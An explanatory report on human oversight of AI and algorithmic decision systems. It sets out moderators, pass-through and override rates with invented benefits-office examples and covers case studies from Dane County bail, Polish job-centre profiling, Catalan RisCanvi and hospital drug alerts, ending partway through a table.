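# Human oversight as a moderating variable in AI decision systems: override rates, written justifications and boundary cases

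## How an AI recommendation becomes a human decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means watching an AI system and stepping in when its output could cause harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Hospitals, courts, employers and welfare agencies all use some form of oversight, and European law requires it for AI systems classed as high-risk.

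In much of this work, an AI or statistical system recommends a decision on a case, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, and a human reviewer with authority over the case accepts the recommendation or decides otherwise. The same software can therefore have very different effects in two offices. All of its errors reach the public if reviewers accept every recommendation, but its accuracy hardly matters if they ignore the recommendations. Statisticians call a variable that changes the strength of an effect in this way a moderator.

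### From data to outcome

Nevada has built such an arrangement for unemployment appeals, which it hears over Zoom and has transcribed. Google software then compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law and produces a recommended decision, which an appeals referee verifies, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Arab Times, reports that the state's employment agency was rolling out the tool in March 2026 after poor accuracy had delayed it. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) cites a cross-state assessment that found AI also used in benefits document processing, fraud detection and eligibility checks.

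An AI recommendation begins to take shape well before a reviewer opens the case, when developers choose what the model will predict. Many systems learn from records of past cases. Developers pick something in those records to predict and fit a model that turns the facts of a new case into a score. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates what decision-makers care about, Y*, from the recorded stand-in that the model predicts, Y. For example, a hospital cares about medical need but has records of the cost of care, and a court cares about reoffending but has data on re-arrests. A model can predict Y very well and still be a poor guide to Y*.

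The agency then turns the score into a recommendation, often to refuse payment if the score is above a cutoff and to pay if it is below. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a recommendation often comes at the end of a series of automated steps, in which the system has selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them. The reviewer may see only the final recommendation.

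Reviewers, for their part, often have information that the software lacks. In the notation of Guerdan and colleagues, X stands for the facts available to the model and Z for the context that only the person has, such as what a social worker learns from a telephone call. The recommendation depends on X alone, while the final decision can depend on all of it:

recommendation = f(X)

decision = g(X, Z, recommendation)

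Z is one of the better reasons to expect that a person could improve on an accurate system. The system may also use information that the person lacks, because a dataset may be too large for anyone to read or an organisation may keep part of it from its staff. Most of the uncertainty about human review is about how much weight the recommendation carries in g, and whether that weight falls when the recommendation is wrong.

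A reviewer overrides a recommendation when the final decision differs from it. This requires authority as well as a different opinion. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output (European Commission, *Article 14* page), but workload and management strongly influence whether they use that power.

Checking whether a decision was right after it takes effect requires ground truth, which is the correct answer or a later outcome against which to score the decision. Sometimes the decision itself determines whether ground truth is ever available. A court can observe whether a released defendant is re-arrested before trial, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. In benefit decisions, the facts that determine eligibility, such as a person's income last month, do not depend on what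 the office decides today. However, the office may be more likely to hear about wrongful refusals than wrongful payments, because an applicant who is wrongly refused may appeal, while one who is wrongly paid has little reason to report the error.

Some decisions may have no independent correct answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the outcome of a legal proceeding can be tested only by another legal proceeding. They also describe a hiring system whose provider treats selection as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection is unfair by the provider's standard. Yet the employer may look at the candidates and judge the process fair, and European non-discrimination law has relied more on context than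 on such ratios. Whether a reviewer is right to override the system could therefore depend on which standard is used.

### Approving each case and watching the system

A person can occupy more than one position on this path. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts the positions with a causal test. A person is "in the loop" if the process would produce no decision unless they acted, and "on the loop" if it would produce one anyway but they could stop or change the result.

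One agency might send a refusal letter only after a reviewer clicks "approve", while another sends every letter at midnight unless a supervisor has stopped it. The two screens could look nearly identical, and stopping a letter has the same effect as declining to approve it. But if nobody comes to work one day, the second agency still sends every letter, while applicants to the first have to wait.

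A mandatory sign-off puts the reviewer in the loop, even when approval has become routine. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for a corrective role, held by a person with the preparation and capacity to intervene. By their definition, someone who approves every case without judgement is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it. Gaube and colleagues use the word more broadly, and treat a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and corrects its mistakes as both user and overseer. Baum and Laux also let one person hold both roles, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks, but they worry that people who run a process lose some of the distance they need to judge it.

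People on the loop also differ in when they can act. A supervisor at a live dashboard can stop a decision before it takes effect, whereas an auditor reading last week's log can only change how the system treats later cases. A supervisor who checks a whole day's letters in one batch can still stop a wrong one, because nobody has posted it yet. A manager can act before the system makes a recommendation, for instance by barring it from recommending refusal when a document is missing, and can revise that limit as results come in.

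*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the label "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. According to the paper, having a person approve each case gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping under a heavy caseload. Reviewing aggregate performance works at high volume but catches harm to individuals late. An agency can mix these arrangements, and the labels apply to particular decisions more than to whole systems. For example, the same office could require a signature on every refusal and let payments go out automatically.

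### Deference, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Two reviewers can accept the same recommendation for different reasons. One reads the file, concludes that the applicant earns too much, and then sees that the system also recommends refusal. The other confirms the refusal without reading the file, because the system recommended it. Only the second reviewer has deferred to the system, but both leave the same entry in the office's records. The EDPS argues that when deference becomes a habit, the process is in effect automated, even if a human formally makes the decision. Some writers call this "quasi-automation".

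Deferring to an AI system does not always lead to a mistake. A reviewer who always defers to a system that is right 91% of the time will also be right 91% of the time.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and so to accept wrong advice. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older psychological definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a substitute for "vigilant information seeking and processing". This definition covers two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when a benefits reviewer confirms a refusal even though a payslip in the file proves the applicant eligible. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when the reviewer overlooks undeclared income that the software failed to flag. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the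 University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told The Nevada Independent that human reviewers using the state's AI appeals tool could trust its decisions too much.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject good advice because it comes from an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* to describe people's habit of choosing a human forecaster over a statistical model that forecasts better. In their example, a university admissions officer could predict applicants' success by reading each file or by using a formula built from past students' results. They suggest that people forgive their own errors more easily than a machine's. For example, a driver who picks a slow detour shrugs it off, but loses confidence in a satellite navigator that makes the same mistake.

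The terms "bias" and "aversion" are easy to use too quickly, because they explain behaviour, and even an observer who knows the correct answer sees only the behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Either can happen without bias or aversion. A reviewer who accepts a wrong refusal may have studied the file and made the same mistake as the software, and one who rejects a correct refusal may have misread a bank statement.

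Having reviewers record a decision before they see the recommendation helps to separate these cases, because it shows whether they later change their minds. An office that shows the recommendation first doesn't get this evidence. Pushing reviewers hard in one direction is also risky. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can lead people to discount sound output, which harms the agency and the people whose cases it decides.

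### An invented benefits office

In this invented example, an office handles 1,000 applications for a benefit. A system recommends paying or refusing each one, and a reviewer must approve or override the recommendation before anything happens, so the reviewers are in the loop. The example assumes that someone knows whether each applicant is actually eligible.

The system recommends refusing 200 applicants, of whom 50 are eligible, and paying the other 800, of whom 40 are ineligible. So 90 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The reviewers reverse 30 of the recommended refusals, 18 rightly and 12 wrongly. They also refuse 8 applicants the system recommended paying, 5 rightly and 3 wrongly.

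| System recommends | Applicant is in fact | Applications | Reviewers override | Recommendation stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Ineligible (system right) | 150 | 12 | 138 |
| Refuse | Eligible (system wrong) | 50 | 18 | 32 |
| Pay | Eligible (system right) | 760 | 3 | 757 |
| Pay | Ineligible (system wrong) | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 38 | 962 |

A wrong refusal leaves an eligible person without money, and a wrong payment gives public money to someone who does not qualify. An office does not have to treat these errors as equally bad, and a reviewer does not have to look equally hard for both.

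The wrong recommendations are not easy to find either. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* uses the hypothetical example of DocBot, a hospital tool that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, compared with 80% for doctors, to raise the question of how often the doctors could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The benefits reviewers have much the same problem, because the 90 wrong recommendations look like the other 910. Any advantage the reviewers have must come from extra information, such as a document the software misread or a conversation with the applicant.

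Few real offices could fill in the table's second column. Without it, the office has only a log of 38 overrides and 962 acceptances. It cannot tell the 23 overrides that corrected an error from the 15 that introduced one, or identify the 67 wrong recommendations that its reviewers accepted. Filling in the column would identify the mistakes but not their causes, since a reviewer may have accepted any of those 67 out of deference, or read it carefully and made an honest error. Even if the office knows what its system recommended and what its staff decided, it still has to work out what the reviewer does to the system's output and how anyone could tell.

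## What it means for human oversight to moderate a system's output

Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*, define a moderator as a variable that "affects the direction and/or strength of the relation" between a cause and an outcome. A reviewer's training or workload could be a moderator, since two reviewers could see identical recommendations and decide very differently because one has more training or half as many files to review. A mediator is a variable that the cause changes and that then changes the outcome.

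Baron and Kenny wrote the article partly because other psychologists kept using "moderator" and "mediator" interchangeably. In one experiment they discuss, noise harmed people's work only when it came at unpredictable moments. Predictability is a moderator there because it determines when noise does harm. If the noise did harm by making people feel they had lost control, that feeling would be a mediator because it would explain how noise affects their work.

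The phrase "human oversight" can refer to a mediator or a moderator. In a benefits office where nothing happens until a reviewer acts, the system's recommendation can affect an applicant only through the reviewer's decision, so the decision is a mediator. The reviewer's training and workload are moderators because they affect how closely that decision follows the recommendation.

### The interaction term and pass-through

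Baron and Kenny test for moderation with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how an outcome differs with each of several variables. The model includes an interaction term, which is the product of the cause and the suspected moderator:

decision = b0 + b1 × recommendation + b2 × oversight + b3 × (recommendation × oversight)

For a benefits decision, let "decision" be 1 for a refusal and 0 for a payment, and let "recommendation" be 1 if the system recommends refusal. "Oversight" is 1 if the reviewer meets some condition of interest, such as being trained in how the software goes wrong. The model predicts the share of applicants refused.

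Suppose the reviewers in the invented benefits office had no such training. A second, trained group handles another 1,000 applications with the same mix of recommendations, and reverses 60 of the 200 recommended refusals and 24 of the 800 recommended payments.

| Reviewers | System recommends | Share refused | In the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Pay | 0.01 | b0 |
| Untrained | Refuse | 0.85 | b0 + b1 |
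| Trained | Pay | 0.03 | b0 + b2 |
| Trained | Refuse | 0.70 | b0 + b1 + b2 + b3 |

Among untrained reviewers, a recommendation to refuse goes with 84 more refusals per hundred applicants than a recommendation to pay, so b1 is 0.84. Among trained reviewers, the difference is only 67 per hundred. The change between the groups, −0.17, is b3, which measures the moderation. If training instead made reviewers refuse five more applicants in every hundred whatever the system recommended, b2 would be 0.05 and b3 would be zero. The office would be stricter, but the system would have the same influence as before.

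The difference of 0.84 is the pass-through, or how much more often reviewers make a decision when the system recommends it than when the system recommends against it. It follows directly from two override rates. If reviewers override a share o1 of recommended refusals, they refuse the remaining 1 − o1. If they override a share o0 of recommended payments, they refuse exactly that share. So:

pass-through = (1 − o1) − o0 = 1 − o1 − o0

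In the original office, pass-through is 1 − 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.84. Counting payments instead of refusals gives the same value. Pass-through is 1 if reviewers accept every recommendation and −1 if they reverse every one. If they refuse a fifth of applicants regardless of the recommendation, they override 80% of recommended refusals and 20% of recommended payments, and pass-through is zero.

Baron and Kenny advise comparing regression coefficients rather than correlations, because a correlation also depends on how much the cause varies. If the system recommended refusing 2% of applicants instead of 20%, and reviewers kept overriding each kind of recommendation at the same rate as before, pass-through would still be 0.84. But the correlation between recommendation and decision would fall from 0.88 to 0.73, and an analyst could easily mistake that drop for a change in the reviewers' behavior.

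### When pass-through measures influence

The system mostly recommends refusal for people who look ineligible, and a reviewer who read the same payslip would often have refused them without the recommendation. A pass-through of 0.84 therefore does not mean the recommendation changed 84% of decisions.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, define several potential decisions for each case: what the person would decide if the system recommended one course, if it recommended the other, and if it recommended nothing. The recommendation can affect the decision in a case only if these differ.

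Nobody can observe more than one of these decisions for the same case. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that an analyst can rerun software on old loan applications, but cannot find out how a loan officer who saw its advice would have decided without it. The officer may also have relied on impressions that nobody wrote down, so adjusting for the recorded facts does not solve the problem.

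Randomly assigning recommendations isolates their effect, at least for groups of cases. If the office tossed a coin to decide which applicants the system would recommend refusing, both groups would have, on average, the same mix of payslips and personal circumstances, so any difference in refusals would be the effect of the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess also introduce the assumption of monotonicity, which means that a recommendation never pushes the person deciding toward the opposite decision. If this holds, pass-through under random assignment equals the share of applications in which the recommendation determines the result.

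Randomising the training alone would be less informative, because it would give an unbiased estimate of the course's effect on pass-through but would not explain that effect. A course that made staff better at reading payslips could bring their decisions closer to those of an accurate system even if they never looked at its recommendations. In that case b3 would be positive, although the recommendations had gained no influence.

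### Why the override rate is not itself a moderator

It is tempting to say that the override rate moderates the system's effect, since a system whose staff often override it has less influence. But an override is simply a comparison between the recommendation and the decision, so it cannot also explain the decision. Let "override" be 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. For yes/no decisions,

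decision = recommendation + override − 2 × (recommendation × override)

An analyst who used overrides as the moderator in the regression would therefore get b0 = 0, b1 = 1, b2 = 1 and b3 = −2, with a perfect fit. Any office with some overrides and some acceptances of each kind of recommendation would produce the same result, whether its reviewers studied each file or decided at random. Baron and Kenny write that moderators "always function as independent variables", which overrides do not.

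High override rates don't explain low pass-through, even when averaged over a whole office, because pass-through is 1 minus the sum of the two override rates. The rates are still useful for measuring moderation by something else. In the invented example, training is the moderator, and the rise from 15% to 30% in overrides of recommended refusals is part of the evidence for its effect.

A moderator has to be in place before the reviewer decides. Examples include training, workload, authority to overrule the system, a duty to give reasons, and the order in which the screen presents information. In the legal experiments of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged cases from testimony with the help of an AI assessment. When the assessment was wrong, participants who gave their verdict before seeing it stayed closer to the testimony than those who saw it first.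 When it was right, seeing it first seemed to help in one experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant in a larger one.

Some of these conditions have effects a manager might not expect. *Bias in the loop* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. The researchers varied the quality of the first three suggestions, whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether accuracy earned them money. Requiring corrections reduced engagement, perhaps because it made flagging an error more work. A simple warning looks more promising. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of participants warned about possible AI errors later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of the others. However, a reviewer can notice an error without acting on it.

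A reviewer's general tendency to override can also serve as a moderator if the office measures it on other cases, such as last year's. The comparison is fair only if reviewers receive similar cases, because if senior staff get the difficult ones, their high override rate may reflect the cases. Even with random allocation, the tendency reflects experience, confidence and anything else that inclines a person to disagree with software, so it can help predict how a reviewer will respond without explaining why. It may also change after months of using the same system.

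### Bail recommendations in Dane County

A court can randomise whether a judge sees an algorithm's recommendations, though it could hardly randomise the recommendations themselves. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe a trial of this kind that ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses age and criminal history to score an arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. A further set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", under which the person signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing.

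Court staff calculated the scores for every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, the judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation. Otherwise, the judge decided without them. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published the counts for 1,891 early cases.

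| Judge saw the recommendation | Formula recommends | Cases | Judge set cash bail | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Signature bond | 599 | 89 | 14.9% |
| No | Cash bail | 344 | 149 | 43.3% |
| Yes | Signature bond | 613 | 70 | 11.4% |
| Yes | Cash bail | 335 | 173 | 51.6% |

Pass-through to cash bail was 0.40 when the judge saw the recommendation and 0.28 when the judge did not. A hidden recommendation can't influence the judge, so the 0.28 must come from the judge and the formula responding to related facts. Showing the recommendation added about 0.12, which is b3 with display as the moderator. The counts imply a margin of error of roughly 0.08 either way. An estimate based only on cases with a printout would have put the formula's influence at 0.40, more than three times the 0.12 that display added.

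This effect is not visible in the average. Imai and colleagues found that the printout made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, out of 943 cases without the printout and 948 with it. But seeing the recommendation raised the use of cash bail by about 8 percentage points where the formula favoured it, and lowered it by about 3 points where the formula favoured a signature bond. The formula favoured a signature bond in nearly twice as many cases as it favoured cash bail, so the two changes almost cancelled out.

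The judge moved towards the formula, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in how well bail decisions matched what people would do if released without bail. They also estimated that following the formula in every case would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble, so the judge's frequent disagreement with it may have helped.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that these counts come from interim data on a single judge. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report, which found similar results. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the recommendation was available and 58% when it was not. Across all cases, 28% of people in the group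 with recommendations and 27% in the group without them committed a new crime before their case ended, a difference that was not significant.

Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons: the scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well, and bail may deter almost nobody. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently because of bail. In Baron and Kenny's terms, the recommendation changed the mediator, but the mediator had little effect on the outcome.

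The trial varied only whether the judge saw the recommendation, so it cannot show how training or a lighter caseload would have changed the judge's response. Research on other courts does not show this either. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review studies of risk scores in criminal justice. They find at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and little evidence on how judges' responses vary from one person or setting to another.

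### Marks labelled as AI or human

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review the same mark of 5 out of 10 on a short piece of student work. They randomly told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grader.

The mark shown to the teachers was always 5, and it was always wrong. Half the teachers saw work with four correct answers out of five, which deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved 2, so the 5 was too lenient. Each teacher could see in a list which answers were correct, and then gave their own mark. The researchers measured how far this was from the fair mark, so a teacher who kept the 5 was 3 points off.

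Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they believed it came from AI. They ended up 1.58 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.38 when they thought a colleague had given it. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38-point gap. The mark and the student's work were identical in both cases, so the label moderated the harsh mark's influence.

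For the lenient mark, the label made no significant difference. Teachers given this mark finished about 1.8 points from the fair mark under the AI label and 1.9 under the human one, further away than teachers given the harsh mark. The estimate of the label's effect is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.63 to 0.41, which includes the 0.30 found for harsh marks. A significant effect in one group and none in another does not establish that the effects differ, so the researchers also fitted a model with an interaction between the AI label and harshness, which was positive and significant.

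Harsh AI marks had a clear effect on teachers under 51 and on those with postgraduate degrees or high confidence with technology, but no significant effect on their older, less educated or less confident colleagues. Age, education and confidence with technology are therefore candidate moderators too, though Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the intervals overlap. The task was also easier than ordinary marking, because teachers had the list in front of them and could work out the fair mark in seconds. Their errors probably came more from reluctance to overrule the grader than from difficulty judging the work. On an ambiguous essay, with thirty more to mark, they might rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement.

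Goulas and colleagues also looked for mediators by asking teachers how able, fair and responsible the grader seemed. They estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. This evidence is weaker than the main result. The explanation requires the AI label to make a harsh grader seem more able, but the paper also reports that teachers rated human graders as more able in both scenarios. Baron and Kenny's method also assumes that the outcome does not affect the mediator, but the teachers answered these questions after giving their marks, when those who had let the 5 stand had a reason to describe the grader as competent.

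## What an override rate measures

Reviewers in the invented benefits office overrode 38 of 1,000 recommendations, an override rate of 3.8%. The rate was 15% for recommended refusals and 1% for recommended payments. All three rates are correct, but a manager who quotes 15% and a critic who quotes 3.8% will seem to disagree.

The overall rate is an average of the other two, weighted by how often the system makes each recommendation:

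0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 1% = 3.8%

The overall override rate can change even when reviewers' behavior does not, because it depends on the mix of recommendations they receive. If the agency lowered its cutoff so that the system recommended refusing 400 applicants instead of 200, and reviewers kept overriding each kind of recommendation at the same rate, the overall rate would rise to 6.6% even though nobody was reading the files more closely. Reporting separate override rates for recommendations to approve and to refuse avoids this problem.

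It is clear what counts as an override in a yes/no decision, but numerical decisions are harder to classify. If the system recommends a monthly benefit of €400, an award of €390 is strictly speaking an override, and so is an award of €100. Researchers sometimes use the "weight of advice" for numerical decisions, which Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the system's. A reviewer who would have awarded €300 alone but awards €390 after seeing the recommendation has moved 90% of the way towards it. The log shows an override even though the recommendation had a large influence.

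Overrides are even harder to measure when the AI produces written output. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much a person edits an AI draft before using it, for example with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. This measures effort better than consequences, since changing "eligible" to "ineligible" in a letter adds only two characters but reverses the decision.

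An average can also hide differences between reviewers. If ten people share the 1,000 applications equally, the 38 overrides could mean that everyone reverses three or four recommendations, or that two people reverse 19 each and the other eight reverse none. In the second case, an applicant's chance of having a recommendation reversed depends mostly on who reviews the file.

### From few overrides to rubber-stamping

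Critics often treat a very low override rate as evidence that reviewers are rubber-stamping decisions. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues note in *Time to Question if We Should* that staff in Polish job centres accepted 99.4% of an algorithm's classifications, "which means the system operated on an almost automated basis". This criticism has legal weight in Europe, where official guidance quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) requires oversight of a decision to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

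Written out in full, the argument needs more than a low rate:

1. Reviewers overrode almost none of the recommendations.
2. A noticeable share of the recommendations were wrong.
3. A reviewer who examined the cases would have recognised many of the wrong ones.
4. A reviewer who recognised a wrong recommendation would have changed it.
5. The change would have appeared in the log as an override.
6. Therefore, the reviewers did not examine the cases.

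The override rate supports only the first premise. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and w the share of right ones that they override. Then:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w

In the benefits office, the override rate is 0.09 × 0.256 + 0.91 × 0.016, or about 3.8%. Perfect reviewers would produce the same rate if the system were wrong in 3.8% of cases. So would reviewers who reversed 3.8% of decisions at random, however accurate the system was.

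Two more invented offices each receive 1,000 recommendations from a system that is wrong ten times. In the first office, reviewers read every file and override only the ten errors. In the second, nobody reads the files, but managers expect to see some disagreement, so staff reverse ten recommendations at random. Both offices have an override rate of 1%, but the first makes no mistakes and the second makes about 20, because its staff leave nearly all the original errors in place and add nearly ten new ones.

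If a faulty update made the system wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases, the careful office's override rate would rise to 10% and the other office's would stay at 1%. A low rate is therefore most worrying when there is separate evidence that the system makes many errors. Without such evidence, an accurate system explains a low rate just as well as inattention does.

Reviewers may also read the files and still override very little. The third premise fails if the error isn't visible in the file. The fourth fails if overriding takes an extra half hour or attracts a supervisor's attention, or if the reviewer has authority on paper but expects a manager to reverse any override. Delobelle and colleagues add that counsellors in Poland accepted classifications almost automatically, even ones they knew were wrong. A counsellor who knows a classification is wrong has looked at the case, so "almost automated"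 may fairly describe the system's effect on the public without describing how carefully staff thought.

### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. The second profile gave access to the widest range of programmes. The third, which covered about a third of unemployed people, shut them out of nearly all programmes, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The counsellor's power to change a profile was important because unemployed people had no right to appeal against theirs.

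The algorithm was a fixed scoring formula based on 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, such as age and education, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 by interviewing the person and ticking options on a screen. Each answer earned points, and the software compared the weighted totals with fixed boundaries to recommend a profile. Counsellors could accept the profile without explanation. Counsellors who wanted to change it saw a warning that the system registered all changes, and had to type a justification that the ministry could later inspect.

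Ministry figures published in 2015 show that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. These figures are compatible because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014 and, at a rate of 0.58%, would change only one or two of their profiles. Since about half of counsellors had changed a profile, it is hard to argue that staff did not know they could disagree. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts corrections "below 4 per cent", which is consistent with the ministry's count but allows for a higher rate in other years.

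Accuracy is a poor explanation for the low override rate, because the algorithm did not predict anything. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry never tried to estimate people's chances of finding work. It adjusted the formula until about 60% of people fell into the second profile and 20% into each of the others. It later changed these targets to 70% and 15%, which it expected to affect the classification of more than a tenth of unemployed people. Counsellors judging independently would be very unlikely to arrive at the same profile as this formula in more than 99 cases out of 100.

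There is better evidence that counsellors were rushed and that overriding was burdensome. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some of the questions. They also give the typed justification as one reason for the low override rate, since writing it took time and exposed the counsellor to ministerial control. The ministry did not try the system without the justification, so the size of its effect is unknown.

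Counsellors also used discretion before the algorithm produced a profile, when they recorded people's answers. The form did not list homelessness as a reason for struggling to find work, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people whose main problem was the lack of a registered address. Others decided whether to record "I would move abroad if the pay were good" as a yes or a no. Such choices could change the score, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that staff sometimes used them to influence the result. If a counsellor did this and then accepted the profile, the log recorded only the acceptance.

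*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that front-line staff were critical of the algorithm in interviews but reluctant to overrule it openly. It points to policy and working conditions as well as staff workarounds. *How Context Matters*, which also studies the Polish system, argues that earlier research focused too much on the mental limitations of individual reviewers. The Polish case therefore supports part of the rubber-stamping charge. Staff had little time and rarely corrected the output, but deference alone does not explain why they corrected it so rarely. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the government decided to scrap the system by December 2019, after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog.

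### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Staff interview a prisoner and record up to 43 risk factors, such as education and history of violence, and a formula rates the person's risk as low, medium or high. The rating feeds into staff reports, which courts consider when deciding on parole and sentence conditions (Singh and Castillo, 2026, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*).

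About a hundred staff members called validators decide whether each rating fits the information that their colleagues entered. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* cites Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, as saying that the algorithm's result matched the validators' decision in 95% of cases, "if not more". The override rate would then be at most 5%. This is an estimate from an interview rather than a published count, and it does not separate raised ratings from lowered ones, although a lower rating may help a prisoner obtain parole and a higher one may hinder it.

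Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias has led professionals using RisCanvi and another Spanish risk tool to disregard their own judgement. A 95% match would not establish this, though it may be true. Validators also seem to have had more time per case than the Polish counsellors. Euronews (2024) cites an audit that found RisCanvi directly affected about 7,713 people in 2022, and reports over 100 validators. If every prisoner had the intended two assessments a year, each validator would handle about three a week. Counsellors in one understaffed Polish office told researchers that it processed 60 to 70 people a day.

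RisCanvi's accuracy also does not show how often validators should have overridden it. In a 2014 evaluation of an earlier version, the tool had rated 77% of the people who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that about 82% of people rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. Validators should not necessarily have overridden those ratings, because a person can pose a real risk and still not reoffend. The later outcome is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular rating was reasonable at the time.

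Some of the agreement between the algorithm and staff may also come from the way staff fill in the form. In focus groups run by Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) for *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, professionals said they sometimes "compensate" for a high value on one item with a lower value on another, so that the final score matches what they think the prisoner deserves. As in Poland, staff have then influenced the algorithm's result before anyone compares it with a human decision.

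A match rate also leaves out prisoners whom nobody has assessed. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. However carefully validators checked ratings, they would have had nothing to correct in those cases.

### Drug-safety alerts

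Hospital doctors reject computer advice far more often. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software may display an alert about an allergy, a dangerous combination or an unsuitable dose, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, such as a list of drug pairs that doctors should not combine, rather than models that learn from data. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

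These figures count only orders that trigger an alert. If doctors place 1,000 orders, receive 50 alerts and override 45 of them, they have overridden 90% of the alerts but gone against the software in 4.5% of their orders. A job centre's algorithm recommends a profile for everyone, so its override rate is a share of all cases. A hospital's override total also depends on whether it counts alerts or decisions, since software that shows the same warning five times can turn one decision into five overrides.

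Poly and colleagues also examined whether the overrides were appropriate. Clinicians and pharmacists compared the doctors' reasons with patient records and criteria based on published guidance, and they mostly agreed with one another. Across the studies, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The variation within a single study is more informative. Nanji and colleagues, whose work on outpatient prescribing is part of the review, found the following:

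| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
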